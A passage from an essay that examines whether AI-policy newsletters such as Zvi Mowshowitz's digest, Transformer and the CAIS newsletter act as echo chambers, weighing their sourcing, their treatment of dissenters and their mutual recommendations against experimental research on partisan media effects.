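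The other rows show what each newsletter covers. OpenAI appears by name in six of Mowshowitz's 38 entries and Anthropic in three, while no entry names a government body. In his entry on regulation, he writes only that someone needs to be responsible in the end, so the list understates what he covers. Friedland's subtitles mention the president, Congress or a federal department in eight months out of ten, and possible harm to users ("AI psychosis" and effects on thinking) in two. His last issue, Friedland (2025), led with OpenAI's change of corporate structure and reported that its foundation's stake was about 26%.

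Six sources are also very few. If one in ten of *Transformer*'s sources were sceptics, an article with six sources would include no sceptics about half the time. With 60 sources, the chance of finding none would fall below 1 in 500. An editor who wants a firm answer should therefore count every source in at least one whole issue, and preferably in ten, because a single week may be unusual.

Counting names also doesn't show which side the writer agrees with. Hashim's article names no speaker from the industry-backed groups and only paraphrases them and links to two posts on X, but he agrees with them that AI was not a top issue for most voters. He then uses polls and advertising data to support part of the safety groups' case. For example, AI ranked above crime in a poll of battleground states, and technology and AI ranked sixth among subjects in Democratic advertising.

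The article's weakest point is its use of Brad Carson, who leads a network of pro-safety campaign groups. Hashim quotes him saying that politics means assembling voters who feel strongly, even if they are few. This may well be true, but it is also what the head of a small single-issue movement would say, and the article quotes nobody from the other side in reply. Later in the same issue, Hashim and colleagues open their selection of the week's arguments with the journalist Sigal Samuel, the researchers Geoffrey Irving and Daniel Kokotajlo, and Senator Elizabeth Warren. All four criticise Anthropic, and the first three want it to stop or slow down.

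### Answered or dismissed

The second table applies the other test to people who oppose the writers' views or whom the writers think are wrong. The first four rows come from *AI #185*, and the last two from Hashim's articles.

| Dissenter | View | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshua Saxe, security specialist | AI helps defenders more than attackers for now | Attackers' gains will keep growing, and AI will let them try every target | Answered |
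| Alex Tabarrok, economist | Little redistribution would be necessary | He assumes that people will go on earning a share of income from work | Answered |
| John Cassidy, journalist | Asks if the AI "job apocalypse" has been postponed | Unemployment should hold steady until displacement gets too fast | Answered, but hard to test |
| Unnamed forecasters | Only 20% of cyberattacks in 2027 will involve AI | "Those guys are often idiots" | Dismissed |
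| Industry-backed campaign groups | AI will not shift votes | Right about most voters, wrong that AI had no effect | Answered |
| Leicht and Ball | Make a deal on federal law now | Make a narrower one | Answered |

Mowshowitz's treatment of Saxe is a fair example of his method, and a reader could come away from it agreeing with Saxe. He quotes Saxe's estimate that criminals might become three times as productive, because software engineers have, and explains why he thinks the number will be far higher. He accuses Saxe of failing to look ahead, but credits him with telling other security specialists that misalignment is not "a conspiracy or a marketing stunt".

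Mowshowitz's answer to Cassidy is less satisfying. He expects displaced workers to find "shadow jobs", work that employers would pay for if they could find people to do it, until AI displaces workers too quickly for this to continue. He would therefore expect unemployment of 4.1% whether a crisis is close or decades away. Events could not prove him wrong unless he named an unemployment figure and a date.

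The word "pilled" is what comes closest to an echo chamber in *AI #185*. It is slang for having accepted a belief that changes how one sees everything. Mowshowitz complains that Tabarrok's scenarios are "decidedly not AGI pilled", meaning that they don't seriously account for an AI that can do whatever people can. He says much the same of some economic forecasts from Anthropic. Under Nguyen's definition, members of an echo chamber must share certain core beliefs, and "pilled" is used to sort people by whether they hold one.

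Mowshowitz also raises an objection that an economist could follow and reply to without knowing the word "pilled". In Anthropic's most extreme scenario, AI automates about 45% of tasks by 2030, pay for manual and service work rises by 33%, and about 8% of workers are idle. Mowshowitz asks why the idle workers don't take the manual and service jobs.

Readers who skim will see less of the reasoning. The contents list of *AI #192* includes the heading "People Just Say Things", a note that "silly people" wonder how a product could make money, and the advice "Do not be an insane person". These are jokes, and regular readers know the tone, but a newcomer sees a judgment of some people before their arguments.

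On this small evidence, Mowshowitz includes many dissenters but insults some of them, while *Transformer* is more polite but gives them less space.

### Who recommends whom

Newsletters on Substack can recommend one another to new subscribers. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) recommends four on AISN's page: the *ML Safety Newsletter*, *AI Frontiers*, *ControlAI* and *The EU AI Act Newsletter*. CAIS publishes the first two. ControlAI is a campaign group that wants to "keep humanity in control". Risto Uuk writes the fourth and has worked for the Future of Life Institute, whose leaders signed CAIS's statement against Anthropic.

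A subscriber who accepted all four would therefore hear mostly from CAIS and its allies. *AI Frontiers* describes itself as a place for debate, so it may carry some disagreement. Uuk's newsletter covers a law that many European officials and companies care about for reasons unrelated to extinction. The list includes no newsletter by a prominent sceptic and none of the other three digests.

The list shows only that AISN recommends those newsletters, not whether they recommend AISN in return. Mutual recommendation is clearer between Mowshowitz and Scott Aaronson. *AI #192* points readers to a reading list from Aaronson, who has praised Mowshowitz's blog. It is fine for people to recommend what they like, but a newcomer who finds the same few names on every list may take this as several independent endorsements.

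### Whether like-minded sources change beliefs

A one-sided digest matters less if like-minded sources don't change what people believe. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues published the largest experiment on this question in *Nature* in 2023, using Facebook around the 2020 US election. They first measured what American adults saw there. For the median user, 50.4% of content came from friends, pages and groups with the same political leaning, and 14.7% came from those with the opposite leaning.

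The researchers then studied 23,377 consenting users and reduced like-minded content for a random subset of them for three months. Such content made up 36.2% of what this group saw, against 53.7% in the comparison group. The group also saw more from the other side and less uncivil language. Yet their attitudes did not measurably change on any of eight scales, such as ideological extremity, dislike of the other party and belief in false claims. The results were precise enough to rule out an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 55th.

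This is strong evidence about a moderate change to one source among many. Participants could still watch television and talk to their families, and most had settled their feelings about the two parties long before the study.

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla made a bigger change to people's main source of news. In a study published in *The Journal of Politics* in 2025, they recruited 763 regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News and offered a random group $15 an hour to watch its rival CNN instead, for up to seven hours a week during September 2020. By the end of the month, these viewers were about five percentage points more likely to believe that people suffer from long Covid, and six points more likely to believe that many other countries had controlled the virus better than the United States. Each channel had been leaving out facts that the other reported. When the payments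 stopped, most viewers went back to Fox and the effects largely faded.

Two other experiments measured trust and hostility, which are closer to what Nguyen means by an echo chamber. In a 2021 study of 1,037 Americans, Andrew Guess and colleagues encouraged people to make either Fox News or the left-leaning HuffPost their browser's home page and to follow it on social media. They found that this had little effect on political opinions but lowered trust in the mainstream media for up to a year. In a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X, published in *Science* in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues moved posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms up or down people's feeds. Seeing fewer of these posts made users feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel about two points colder.

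None of these experiments involved specialist newsletters, which differ in important ways. Someone who gets most of their AI news from one digest resembles a Fox viewer more than a Facebook user, because the digest's editors choose which facts they see. AI policy is also newer than party politics, so opinions about it are probably easier to change. But subscribers chose the newsletter, often because they already shared its worries, and some know the subject well enough to notice what it leaves out. A digest is more likely to affect what readers know and whom they trust than to convince sceptics that its worries are justified.

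One of the newsletters could test this by recruiting 800 of its subscribers and paying a random half to read *AI as Normal Technology* alongside their usual digest for two months. That newsletter is written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt that superintelligence is close. A sample of this size would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. A survey afterwards should test readers on recent facts that only one of the two newsletters had reported, ask them for forecasts with dates, and ask how much they trust particular critics. If the extra newsletter mainly improved their knowledge, the digest had been leaving things out. If they read it carefully and came away trusting its writers even less, the digest would have a problem that is harder to fix than missing coverage.
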